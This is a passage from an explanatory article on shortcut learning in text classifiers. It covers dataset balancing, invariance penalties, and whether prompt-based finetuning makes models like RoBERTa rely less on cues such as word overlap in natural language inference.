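where R_e is the average loss in environment e, w is a number that multiplies all the model's scores, and the derivative is taken at w = 1. The penalty is zero only if making the model more or less confident would not reduce the loss in any environment. A model that relies on the name would benefit from more confidence where the name is always right and from less where it is sometimes wrong, so it can't avoid the penalty in both.

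With a strong penalty (λ = 100), accuracy was 73% when the name was helpful and 67% when it was misleading. The penalty reduced the gap from 30 points to 6, but accuracy on the original reviews fell from 76% to 72%. The method doesn't require anyone to label the names, but it needs environments in which the shortcut varies. Grunenwald and colleagues built such environments themselves, and they note that earlier research found little benefit from using MNLI's existing genres as environments.

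### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

Even if developers could balance every word, Gardner and colleagues' standard may be the wrong goal. Eisenstein (2022) argues in *Informativeness and Invariance* that words can predict a label for different reasons. If reviewers tend to praise pizza and criticize sushi, "pizza" predicts a positive review. But in "the pizza was delicious", replacing "pizza" with "sushi" doesn't change the sentiment, while replacing "delicious" with "greasy" does. "Pizza" is likely to stop predicting praise when reviewers have other tastes, whereas "delicious" predicts praise because of its meaning.

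Making words like "delicious" and "not" uninformative about sentiment would require very strange data. Suppose 95% of positive reviews contain a phrase like "is delicious" and 5% one like "isn't disappointing", while 80% of negative reviews contain "is disappointing" and 20% "isn't delicious". "Delicious" then predicts a positive review and "isn't" a negative one, even if nothing went wrong in collecting the data. To make both words uninformative, half of the positive reviews would have to contain "isn't disappointing" and half of the negative ones "isn't delicious". Even then, adding or removing "not" would change a review's sentiment, so a word can matter to the label even when it is uninformative on its own.

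Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, turn this distinction into two measures:

- A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if something else that fits the sentence replaced the feature.
- Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question.

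A director's name in a film review is unlikely to be either necessary or sufficient for predicting the label, so it is irrelevant. In natural language inference, negation is often necessary but not sufficient. The premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", and nobody could tell without the word "not", but not every pair containing "not" is a contradiction.

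Joshi and colleagues place word overlap in the necessary group as well. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The teacher paid the doctor". A model should ignore an irrelevant feature but has to use a necessary one together with the rest of the sentence.

They tested what this means for balancing by training RoBERTa-large on MNLI and examining two features. The irrelevant feature was "!!", which they had added to some hypotheses, and the necessary one was word overlap. For each feature, they made the labels equally common among examples with it and among examples without it, then trained the model on one group and tested it on the other. Accuracy was about the same with and without "!!". But models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments, although overlap did not predict the label in their training data.

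The two kinds of pair require different knowledge. A high-overlap entailment may depend on "whole week" and "entire week" meaning the same thing, while a low-overlap one may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. Balancing doesn't teach a model either fact. The experiment is a harsh test, though, because developers who balance a data set would normally train on both kinds.

Erasing a necessary feature from a model's internal representation also hurts performance. When Joshi and colleagues erased word overlap, accuracy fell sharply on non-entailment pairs with high overlap, but erasing "!!" had little effect. This may help explain why BERT lost about 15 points on MNLI when Ravuru and Srivastava applied LEACE.

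Balancing leaves necessary features in place. Joshi and colleagues measured how easily a simple classifier could recover each feature from the model's representation. After subsampling, this measure fell from 47.6 to 10.2 for "!!" but stayed almost the same for word overlap (3.5 and 3.6). A model that still represents a shortcut after balancing may therefore be using it properly, as part of a larger pattern.

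RoBERTa-large correctly classified 94% of the non-entailment pairs with high word overlap in MNLI's own test data, but only 56% of the non-entailment pairs in HANS. BERT's accuracy fell from 82% to 13%. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives, so part of the drop may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on word overlap.

Ravuru and Srivastava provide some evidence on words like "amazing" from two sets of film reviews. They found features strongly associated with a label and had enough examples to test 13 of them on BERT. Rewriting the reviews to remove a feature while keeping the sentiment changed the model's predictions by less than one percentage point on average. BERT apparently didn't depend on any of these features, and balancing the data on them made almost no difference to accuracy. The test used a single training run and doesn't show whether BERT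 would understand "not amazing".

### When balancing leaves a dependence in place

Balancing can also fail for a single, known shortcut. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, study a form of reweighting in which each example has the weight

P(Y)P(Z)/P(Y, Z),

where Y is the label and Z is the shortcut. In the 1,000-example data set, these are the same weights as before. Where a shortcut is rare, however, this method leaves it rare instead of making all groups equal.

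Schrouff and colleagues planted shortcuts in images of handwritten digits and in Amazon reviews. The digit task was to tell small numbers from large ones, and the shortcut was a band of colored noise at the top of the image. A model trained on the original, unbalanced data was 94% accurate on similar images, 72% on images where color and label were unrelated, and 38% on the worst group. The table shows the results after balancing.

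| Task | Complication | Accuracy on data like the balanced training set | Accuracy on data without the correlation | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | None | 87% | 88% | 84% |
| Digits | A second shortcut, which nobody balanced | 77% | 65% | 56% |
| Digits | Color depends on the label as well as on Z | 90% | 67% | 0% |
| Amazon reviews | The text influences the label | 57% | 58% | 40% |

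Balancing worked well in the simplest case. In the second case, a green cross in one corner of the image also predicted the label, and the model could use that instead.

In the third case, the noise was one color if either Y or Z was 1 and another if both were 0. Balancing makes Y and Z independent, but the color still carries information about the label. If Y and Z are each 1 half the time, two-thirds of the images with the first color have the label 1, and none of those with the second color do. So a developer can balance the right factor and still leave a shortcut in the input.

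The Amazon task was to predict whether readers had found a review helpful, and the shortcut was an odd spelling of common words. The balanced model's accuracy no longer depended much on the shortcut, but it was low. A model trained with only the classes balanced scored 66% on data like its training set, 56% on data without the correlation between the shortcut and the label, and 9% on its worst group.

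Balancing can create a new correlation. Suppose reviews with one spelling get more helpful votes for reasons unrelated to their quality. To even out the votes, balancing gives less weight to the helpful reviews with that spelling, many of which are good, and more to the unhelpful ones. Spelling and quality, which were unrelated before, are now correlated. A penalty that forces the model's predictions to be independent of spelling would then discard information about quality. In Schrouff and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked better on the original data than on the balanced data.

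They recommend working out how the label, the text and the shortcut influence one another before balancing anything. For most text datasets nobody fully knows this, but it's often possible to tell whether the label came before the text (as when a crowdworker writes a sentence to contradict another) or after it (as when readers vote on a review).

### Associations worth keeping

Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that some associations are useful because people leave so much unsaid. In 2022, a sensible person asked to name the president of the United States would have said "Joe Biden", although the right answer would have been different in a conversation about 2019 or the television series *The West Wing*. Readers also assume, unless told otherwise, that someone who receives a gift is happy. Balancing these associations out of a dataset would leave a model with no default when the context is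 unclear.

This is a better argument for keeping knowledge about the world than for keeping accidents of data collection. A default assumption that sentences with "nobody" are contradictions, for example, is not useful. Defaults can also go out of date, as the one about the president did in January 2025.

Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, which they think developers should try to remove even when the stereotypes reflect real patterns. Grunenwald and colleagues tested one such case, predicting people's professions from their biographies. In the training data, 80% or 99% of people had the gender typical of their profession, and nobody in the test data did. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, accuracy was 43% with ordinary training and 79% with the invariance penalty. For attorneys and paralegals, however, accuracy with the penalty was only 47%.

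Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest adding examples of negation, sarcasm and other constructions that change what words convey, instead of balancing datasets further. They also want models to be able to decline to answer. A RoBERTa model finetuned on film reviews classified "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" as positive with 99.99% confidence, although the surprise could have been good or bad.

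A final suggestion is to finetune on only a few examples, or skip finetuning, and rely more on what the model learned in pretraining. A model that isn't finetuned on a large dataset can't pick up most of that dataset's shortcuts, though it may already have learned others from its pretraining text.

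## How does prompt-based finetuning turn classification into filling in a word?

Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest finetuning on only a few examples. This works poorly with a classifier head, because the new output layer has to learn what the labels mean from those examples alone. Prompt-based finetuning avoids this problem by having the model fill in a blank with its pretrained output layer.

### From a sentence pair to a loss

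A prompt has two parts. The template is a text pattern that holds the input and the blank, and the verbalizer matches each label with a word. A common template for natural language inference is

premise? ____, hypothesis

with "yes" for entailment, "maybe" for neutral and "no" for contradiction. The cat-and-mouse pair becomes "The cat chased the mouse? ____, the mouse chased the cat."

The model turns the blank and its context into a list of numbers, h (1,024 of them in RoBERTa-large). Its pretrained output layer already holds a list of the same length, w, for every word in its vocabulary. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives that word's score. A softmax then turns the scores of the three label words into probabilities:

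p(label | pair) = exp(w_label · h) / Σ exp(w_label′ · h),

where the sum runs over the three labels. Another word, such as "meanwhile", may fit the blank better than any of the three, but its score doesn't count.

Suppose the scores for the cat-and-mouse pair are 2, 1 and 0 before finetuning and 1, 3 and 0 afterward:

| Label | Word | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
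|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | yes | 2 | 67% | 1 | 11% |
| Neutral | maybe | 1 | 24% | 3 | 84% |
| Contradiction | no | 0 | 9% | 0 | 4% |

A zero-shot classifier would use the first set of probabilities and answer "entailment". If the correct label is "neutral", this answer is wrong and the cross-entropy loss is −ln(0.24), or about 1.41. Finetuning adjusts the model's pretrained weights to reduce this loss, here to 0.17.

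Classifier-head finetuning uses the same softmax and loss but replaces the word lists with new lists of numbers, one for each label. With three labels, RoBERTa-large needs 3,072 new numbers, which start at random. Before training, each label therefore gets a probability of roughly a third, whatever the sentences mean, and the loss is about 1.10. The prompt starts out worse on this invented pair but better on average. With the prompt and no finetuning, RoBERTa-large gets about 51% of MNLI right, compared with 33% for guessing.

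### Pattern-exploiting training and a simpler version

Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, introduced pattern-exploiting training (PET), a method of this kind. They argued that a few examples often don't reveal what the task is. Suppose a review praising a pizza has label A, and one complaining about the price of sushi has label B. A third review says that the pizza was average and not worth the price. From the examples alone, it could have either label, but if we know the task is to find reviews that mention prices, the label must be B. A prompt can supply some of this missing information about the task.

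PET has three steps:

1. Write several prompts for the task and finetune a separate model with each one on the small labeled set.
2. Have these models label a large set of unlabeled texts together, by averaging their scores and converting the averages to probabilities.
3. Train an ordinary classifier-head model on those probabilities.

The final model therefore has a classifier head, and the prompts are used to produce its training data. In the first step, Schick and Schütze also kept training the models to predict ordinary hidden words, to help them remember more of what they learned in pretraining. This helped most with ten labeled examples.

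The table shows RoBERTa-large's accuracy on MNLI.

| Labeled examples | Classifier head | PET |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 42% |
| 50 | 46% | 64% |
| 100 | 48% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 85% |

PET also used the unlabeled texts and combined several models, so these gains don't isolate the effect of the prompt. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) made a cleaner comparison in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*. They finetuned a single model with a single prompt on 16 examples per label. On MNLI, the prompt-based model averaged 68.3% and the classifier-head model 45.8%, which is below the zero-shot result. But the classifier head did much better on CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, perhaps because ungrammatical sentences are unlike RoBERTa's pretraining text.

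Gao and colleagues also varied the prompt on SNLI, again with 16 examples per label:

| Template | Words for entailment, neutral, contradiction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| premise? ____, hypothesis | yes, maybe, no | 77.2% |
| premise hypothesis ____ | yes, maybe, no | 65.8% |
| hypothesis? ____, premise | yes, maybe, no | 62.9% |
| premise? ____, hypothesis | maybe, no, yes | 60.6% |
| None (classifier head) | None | 48.4% |

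Moving the blank or shuffling the label words lowered scores by more than ten points, but even a prompt with the wrong words outperformed the classifier head. Prompting's advantage shrank as the training set grew. On SNLI, the full method, which also puts solved examples in the input, and classifier-head finetuning scored about the same once there were about 256 examples per label.

### How many labeled examples is a prompt worth?

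Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, trained RoBERTa-large either with a prompt or with a classifier head on data sets of increasing size, starting from ten examples. For each level of accuracy that both methods reached, they compared how many examples each one needed, then averaged the differences. On MNLI the prompt saved about 3,500 examples, with an uncertainty of about 500.

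An experiment replaced label words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names to test how much the words' meaning contributed, since nothing links a given name to entailment before training. The table shows how many examples each kind of prompt saved compared with a classifier head. RTE and CB are small inference data sets, BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, and WiC asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences.

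| Task | Ordinary label words | First names |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3,506 | 3,355 |
| BoolQ | 752 | 453 |
| RTE | 282 | −122 |
| CB | 90 | 12 |
| WiC | −424 | −70 |

On MNLI, using random names as label words worked almost as well as using ordinary words. A prompt with random names doesn't enable the model to do the task before finetuning, so that ability can't explain most of the benefit there. Le Scao and Rush suggest that the template itself helps and that the model learns to use the new label words once it has enough data. On the small data sets RTE and CB, the meaning of the words accounted for most or all of the benefit.

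The table uses the best of four runs at each data size, and averaging them instead changes some of these figures a lot. With the average, the saving on MNLI rises to about 4,500 examples, the saving on RTE falls to 72, and the loss on WiC becomes a gain of 447. A saving of 3,500 examples also matters little to a developer who already has all of MNLI.

### Three reasons to expect less reliance on shortcuts

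None of these comparisons measured shortcuts, but they suggest three ways in which prompts might reduce reliance on them.

The simplest reason to expect prompt-based finetuning to reduce shortcut learning is that a model that needs fewer examples has less opportunity to learn the shortcuts in them. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda, 2022) describes this expectation before testing it. By McCoy and colleagues' counts, a random sample of 48 MNLI pairs would probably contain no pair in which the premise includes every word of the hypothesis, so a model could learn little from it about whether full overlap signals entailment. A sample of 1,536 would contain about eight such pairs labeled entailment and one with a different label. But small samples also create accidental shortcuts. If a word appears in three of 48 examples, and each of the three labels has 16 examples,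 there is about a one-in-ten chance that all three examples containing the word have the same label. The benefit of needing fewer examples also disappears if the developer uses the full training set.

A prompt also avoids adding a new output layer. According to *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), a randomly initialized output layer can damage the rest of the model, because the lower layers change while the new layer is still learning. On ten image data sets, finetuning the whole model gave 2% higher accuracy than training only the output layer when the test data resembled the training data, but 7% lower accuracy when they did not. Training the output layer first and then the whole model gave the best results on both kinds of data. If the same is true of text, developers could get some of the benefit of a prompt while still using a new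 output layer.

Finally, a model that can already do part of the task may need to change less during finetuning, so it may keep more of its grammatical knowledge. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, make this argument mathematically, by looking at how strongly the loss pushes on the model's outputs at the start of finetuning. With cross-entropy, the push on each label's score is the label's predicted probability minus the correct one (1 for the right label, 0 for the others). For the cat-and-mouse pair, it is 0.67 for "yes", −0.76 for "maybe" and 0.09 for "no". Malladi and colleagues assume that, with a suitable prompt, this push shrinks to zero as the pretrained model becomes infinitely wide, because such a model would already solve the task. They show that finetuning can then leave the model's internal features nearly fixed. With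 a random output layer, the push does not shrink to zero, however good the pretrained model is.

RoBERTa-large is far from this ideal on MNLI, where it gets about half the pairs wrong before finetuning. The argument also assumes that the model's initial knowledge is worth keeping. If the model learned a shortcut during pretraining, a prompt may preserve that too. Results on challenge sets have been mixed, and Kavumba et al. and Utama et al. both found that models still rely on shortcuts after prompt-based finetuning.

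### Does predicting hidden words protect against shortcuts?

Pretraining itself might make models less dependent on individual words, whichever output layer developers use later. Chiang (2023), in *On a Benefit of Masked Language Model Pretraining*, argues that networks tend to learn simple features first, and that a single word is simpler than its context. Learning to predict hidden words can make the context as easy to use as a single word.

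The name "Spielberg" in film reviews illustrates the argument. Suppose that half of all reviews are positive, that the name appears in 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones, and that the rest of the review always determines the sentiment. A classifier that uses only the name is right 90% of the time. If the place where the name might be is hidden instead, a perfect model assigns the name a probability of 90% in a positive review and 10% in a negative one. This prediction depends only on the context, and it reveals the sentiment every time.

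Chiang makes three assumptions:

- One can separate the input into a shortcut, X₁, and the remaining context, X₂.
- X₁ predicts the label Y well, but not perfectly.
- X₂ determines Y completely.

Let Π be the probability of each value of X₁ given X₂, which is what a perfect masked-word model would predict. Chiang proves that

I(Π; Y) ≥ I(X₁; Y),

where I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Once Π is known, the actual word adds no information about the context, and therefore none about the label. So Π must be at least as informative as the word. A second theorem shows that some learning algorithm can learn from Π about as quickly as from X₁. It does not prove that ordinary finetuning will do so, and in practice developers feed the model the full text rather than Π.

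Chiang therefore tested the idea on detecting hate speech and on finding names of people, places and organizations. Every hateful post in the hate speech training data mentioned a minority group, and mentions of groups were the shortcut words. In the other task, the shortcut words were the names. He pretrained BERT-sized models on each task's training texts, in some cases never hiding the shortcut words, then finetuned them. The table shows how often the hate speech models flagged harmless posts that mentioned a group, and the name-finding models' F1 score on names that were not in the training data.

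| Pretraining | Harmless posts flagged | F1 on new names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 38.7 |
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 56.5 |
| An equal number of random words left visible | 25.7% | 56.5 |
| Shortcut words left visible | 32.5% | 53.2 |

Leaving the shortcut words visible made the models rely on them more, as the theory predicts, while performance on ordinary test data barely changed. Even then, pretraining reduced false alarms by about 14 points, which means much of its benefit has another cause. The theory also deals with individual words, whereas word overlap is a relation between two sentences.

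These results concern pretraining and don't show that prompts help. Chiang finetuned all the models with a new layer on top, so a classifier-head model can benefit from the same protection. *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?* (2021) compares prompts with output layers and finds that prompts work under weaker conditions, but its analysis keeps the pretrained model frozen and its experiments use artificial data.

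### Newer masked models and generative models

In *It's All in The [MASK]* (February 2025), Clavié, Cooper and Warner applied the idea to ModernBERT, a 2024 successor to BERT. They trained its 395-million-parameter version on 20 million examples from FLAN, a large collection of tasks written as instructions, choosing examples whose answer fits in a single blank. When a label is too long for one blank, the prompt lists the options as letters and the model predicts a letter. The trained model can attempt new tasks without further finetuning. It scored 43% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question, while RoBERTa-large scored 33% after the same training. They attribute the gap mainly to RoBERTa-large's less varied pretraining data.

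They then finetuned their model on seven ordinary classification tasks and compared it with a ModernBERT that had a classifier head. Their model averaged 84.7%, compared with 84.4% for the classifier-head model, and scored 91.0% on MNLI, compared with 90.8%. With full training sets, predicting a word brought almost no gain in ordinary accuracy. Even this small difference may come from the 20 million extra examples, which the classifier-head model did not have. The paper includes no tests of shortcut learning.

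Generative models can do the same thing without a masked word. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced T5. It receives an MNLI pair as text, with the two sentences marked "premise" and "hypothesis", and outputs "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". GPT-style models predict the next word, so their blank comes at the end of the prompt. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023) finetuned models of this kind, from the OPT family, using label words and a template that only adds a question mark.

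The worked example takes the softmax over only the three label words, but the usual loss for generated labels takes it over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the three label words together have only a 10% chance of coming next. The probability of "maybe" is then 2.4% instead of 24%, and the loss rises from 1.41 to 3.71. The extra 2.30, which is −ln(0.10), trains the model to answer with one of the allowed words. If a label takes several words or word pieces, the loss is the sum of −ln of each piece's probability, given the prompt and the pieces before it.

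In recent comparisons, generating the label had no general advantage over using a classifier head. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, sorted patents into categories with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The best models from the two methods did not differ significantly. Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, finetuned Qwen3 models on five multiple-choice benchmarks, either to output the letter of the right answer or to score each answer with a new output layer. Models with the new layer did two to three points better at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, but the two methods did not differ significantly above 3 billion.

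Their zero-shot results also suggest that how much a prompt helps before finetuning depends on the model. When asked for a letter, the smallest Qwen3 model averaged 41% and the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 83%, while guessing would give 35%.

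## Does prompt-based finetuning rely less on shortcuts?

In direct comparisons, prompt-based finetuning does only slightly better than classifier-head finetuning on challenge sets for word overlap. After either kind of finetuning, models tend to answer "entailment" when two sentences contain the same words. They make this mistake less often when prompted zero-shot, but some of that advantage may come from a bias against answering "yes".

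### From zero-shot to 512 examples per label

Utama and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on three tasks, each paired with a challenge set for word overlap:

- They tested models for MNLI on HANS.
- They tested models for QQP, the Quora question pairs, on PAWS, where the two questions in a pair share their words but may differ in meaning.
- They tested models for SNLI on the Scramble Test, which consists of comparisons. "The woman is more cheerful than the man" entails itself and contradicts "The man is more cheerful than the woman".

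They finetuned on 16 to 512 examples per label, with five random samples at each size, and took the median score. For MNLI and SNLI, they used the prompt with "yes", "maybe" and "no". HANS has only two labels, so they added the probabilities of "maybe" and "no" to get the probability of non-entailment. The table gives F1 scores (out of 100) for QQP and PAWS and accuracy for the rest.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble |
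|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, zero-shot | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Prompt, 512 examples per label | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| Classifier head, 512 examples per label | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 86.5 | 49.8 |

Finetuning with the prompt raised scores on ordinary data by 33 to 47 points and lowered scores on the challenge sets by 8 to 22 points. It scored at most three points higher than finetuning with a classifier head on any test, and its lead was no larger on the challenge sets than on ordinary data.

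Differences this small may be due to chance. Among the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues finetuned, accuracy on non-entailment pairs with lexical overlap ranged from 5% to 55%. Those pairs make up a sixth of HANS, so this variation alone could move the overall score by about eight points.

The overall HANS score also doesn't show that the finetuned models' accuracy rose on entailment pairs and fell on non-entailment pairs as the training set grew. On the lexical overlap pairs, median accuracy reached 100% for entailment and dropped below 10% for non-entailment.

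Utama and colleagues checked whether the decline depended on the choice of prompt or model. Three prompts with automatically chosen label words, such as "fine", "plus" and "otherwise", gave nearly the same result, with HANS accuracy falling from 61% to 62% zero-shot to 53% to 56% after finetuning. Two BERT models and a smaller RoBERTa started at 55% to 58% and fell to about 50%.

A larger training set also means more training steps, so they varied the two separately. With their batch size of 8, one pass through 512 examples per label takes 192 steps, as do 16 passes through 32 examples per label. After the same number of steps, the models trained on fewer examples did better on HANS. In both cases, accuracy on the conflicting pairs dropped early and then stayed low. Longer training can help when the training set is much larger. Tu and colleagues found this with all of MNLI, and *Lexical Generalization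 Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) also reports it. A full training set contains conflicting examples that the model can learn from, but a small sample may have almost none.

### Does the zero-shot model understand the sentences?

Utama and colleagues conclude that finetuning destroys useful knowledge from pretraining. But a model that rarely answers "yes" would do well on the conflicting half of HANS even if it didn't understand the sentences.

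As a rough check, we can calculate from the overall scores how much more often the model answers "entailment" when that is correct than when it isn't. The difference is zero for a model that answers "entailment" equally often in both halves, however strongly it prefers one answer. Since "entailment" is correct in one half and wrong in the other, and the halves are equal in size, the difference is twice the overall accuracy minus 100%. That is about 25 points zero-shot and 10 points after finetuning.

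A bias against answering "yes" therefore can't explain the whole zero-shot score, and finetuning did make the model's answers less informative. But 25 points doesn't show much understanding, since a model that answered "entailment" for 60% of the entailments and 35% of the non-entailments would do as well. The zero-shot model scored higher on HANS (62.6%) than on MNLI (51.1%) only because HANS has fewer labels, which makes guessing more accurate. It beat guessing by 13 points on HANS and by 18 on MNLI.

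Accuracy can also exaggerate the loss. Suppose a finetuned model gives "yes" a probability of 95% when the premise entails the hypothesis and 70% when it doesn't. It will answer "entailment" every time, even though its probabilities separate the two cases. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, correct for such preferences by subtracting each answer's average score across the test set before choosing the highest. When they removed all the nouns from MNLI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 22% of its above-chance performance without the correction and 49% with it. Utama and colleagues don't report a correction, so some of the knowledge that seemed to disappear may still have been in the model.

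*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports separate scores for each half of HANS for chat models from 2023. The paper tests these models zero-shot and with three random MNLI examples in the input. Neither method changes the model's weights. The table shows accuracy on lexical overlap, with entailment pairs first and non-entailment pairs second.

| Model | Zero-shot | e + n − 100 | With three examples | e + n − 100 |
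|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97% / 100% | 97 | 97% / 99% | 96 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 70% / 84% | 53 | 93% / 39% | 32 |
| Mistral-7B | 54% / 96% | 50 | 84% / 85% | 69 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 75% / 42% | 17 | 100% / 0% | 0 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 67% / 41% | 8 | 100% / 4% | 4 |

GPT-4 handled both halves well. Mistral-7B looked robust on the conflicting pairs partly because it tended not to answer "entailment", and the three examples made it more balanced. The same kind of input pushed GPT-3.5-Turbo, ChatGLM3-6B and LLaMA2-Chat-70B strongly toward "entailment". Three examples can hardly teach a model that overlap predicts entailment, so they probably brought out an existing tendency. Finetuning on a small sample may do something similar.

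### Sixteen examples per label

Kavumba and colleagues tested the idea that a prompt-based model avoids shortcuts because it is finetuned on so few examples. They finetuned RoBERTa-large on 16 examples per label from MNLI or SNLI, using the same prompt as Utama and colleagues, and averaged three runs. The table shows accuracy on HANS.

| Kind of overlap | MNLI model, entailment | MNLI model, non-entailment | SNLI model, entailment | SNLI model, non-entailment |
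|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 99.0% | 9.3% | 87.8% | 57.0% |
| Subsequence | 99.6% | 3.9% | 90.9% | 20.6% |
| Constituent | 97.4% | 8.9% | 95.3% | 17.6% |
| Average | 98.7% | 7.4% | 91.3% | 31.7% |

The MNLI model had a shortcut gap of 91 points after training on just 48 examples. The SNLI model did better, but its non-entailment scores had standard deviations of 10 to 18 points across runs. Utama and colleagues describe a gradual decline as the training set grows, whereas these MNLI models were already near the bottom at the smallest size. The two teams chose their training settings differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

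Joshi and colleagues warn that HANS contains grammar that is rare in MNLI, but this can't explain many of the mistakes here. The MNLI model answered "entailment" for "The lawyers helped the judge" and "The judge helped the lawyers", which both have very simple grammar.

Kavumba and colleagues also shuffled the words within each sentence. The MNLI model still answered "entailment" for about 90% of the pairs in both halves, so word order barely affected its answers. They conclude that their models hardly use the meaning of the sentences. The SNLI model is a partial exception. Its accuracy on non-entailment pairs with lexical overlap fell from 57% to 17% after shuffling, so it must have been using word order for some of those pairs.

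More data seems to help more than a prompt does. Ravuru and Srivastava's classifier-head RoBERTa-base, trained on all of MNLI, did far better on all three kinds of non-entailment pairs despite being smaller. Tu and colleagues' RoBERTa-large, also trained on all of MNLI, did better on HANS overall than both the zero-shot and the finetuned models in the Utama comparison. These experiments differ in many ways, but together they suggest that accuracy on HANS falls over the first few hundred training examples and recovers once the training set contains enough examples that conflict with the shortcut.

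Larger models have the same problem in a milder form. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) finetuned two models on a small part of MNLI to write out the label. Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.9% on the entailment half of HANS and 39.2% on the non-entailment half, and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 99.2% and 45.1%. Both scored at least 92% on ordinary MNLI pairs.

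### Cues in the hypothesis alone

A second kind of shortcut relies on cues in the hypothesis alone, such as negation words. To find pairs with such cues, Kavumba and colleagues trained classifier-head RoBERTa models on the hypotheses without the premises. They marked a test pair as having a cue if most of these models labeled it correctly, then compared how their prompt-based models performed on pairs with and without cues.

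| Data set | Accuracy of the hypothesis-only models | Prompt-based model, pairs with cues | Prompt-based model, pairs without cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 90.1% | 69.5% | 38.6% |
| SNLI | 71.9% | 82.2% | 67.1% |

The 90.1% is hard to believe. An earlier study with a simpler classifier got 53.9%, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis got 54.3% with another simple one. Kavumba and colleagues suggest that the old figure was out of date because RoBERTa is a stronger model. But *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov, 2021) reports only 60% with BERT and 58% with BART, another pretrained model. On SNLI, its models scored 70% to 71%, close to the RoBERTa result, so RoBERTa's strength would have to add about 30 points on one data set and hardly any on the other.

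The figure is also slightly higher than the 89.1% that Tu and colleagues got from RoBERTa-large with both sentences as input. The most likely explanation is a mistake, perhaps that the model had access to the premises. In that case, the MNLI pairs "without cues" are the tenth of the test set that is hardest for RoBERTa, and almost any model would do worse on them. The 31-point gap is therefore poor evidence of a shortcut.

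The SNLI split is more credible. The prompt-based model scored 11 points lower on the pairs without cues than on the whole test set. Asael and colleagues trained a BERT with a classifier head on all of SNLI, and it scored 10 points lower on a similar set of hard pairs. The two sets differ, but the comparison gives no evidence that the prompt reduced reliance on these cues.

Models may still use cues when they can do the task without them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight newer language models, without finetuning them, on sentence pairs created in late 2026, some in MNLI's style and some designed to avoid the best-known cues. The models scored 93% to 98% on the latter when given the full sentences. After the researchers removed the nouns, every model kept more of its performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others, because words such as "not" could still reveal the answer.

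### A task where small training sets caused no harm

Kavumba and colleagues found one encouraging result, on a test of common sense, COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives). In one question, a host cancels a party, and the model must choose whether the cause was that she was certain she had the flu or that she worried she would catch it. Some right answers contain words that let a model identify them without the question. An earlier study had divided COPA by whether a model could pick the answer from the options alone.

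| Training examples | Answer-only cue present | No answer-only cue |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 79.1% | 77.4% |
| 16 | 77.0% | 77.4% |
| 32 | 77.7% | 76.8% |
| 64 | 80.2% | 78.1% |
| 100 | 84.6% | 80.0% |

On COPA, the prompt-based model did about equally well on both sets with up to 32 training examples. The gap between them grew to almost five points at 100 examples, still far smaller than the gaps on HANS. The model fills the blank in COPA with one of the two options rather than a label word, so it can't default to a label such as "yes".

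A second split of COPA gave a worse result. Kavumba and colleagues shuffled the words within the options and found that RoBERTa could still answer 78% of the questions. They took this as evidence of a shortcut that links words in the question to words in the answer. After finetuning on just eight examples, the prompt-based model scored 83.0% on the questions with this supposed shortcut and 55.7% on the rest. Eight examples are too few to teach such a shortcut, so the model either learned it in pretraining or found the remaining questions harder for other reasons. The shuffled options also contain useful words, and linking "flu" to a cancelled party is part of the common sense that COPA tests.

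### Which feature a model picks up

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, suggest why so few examples can lead a model to a shortcut. They propose that the choice between a core feature and a shortcut depends on how easily the model can extract each feature after pretraining and how much evidence the training data contain against the shortcut. They measure this evidence as the share of training examples in which the shortcut is present without the core feature.

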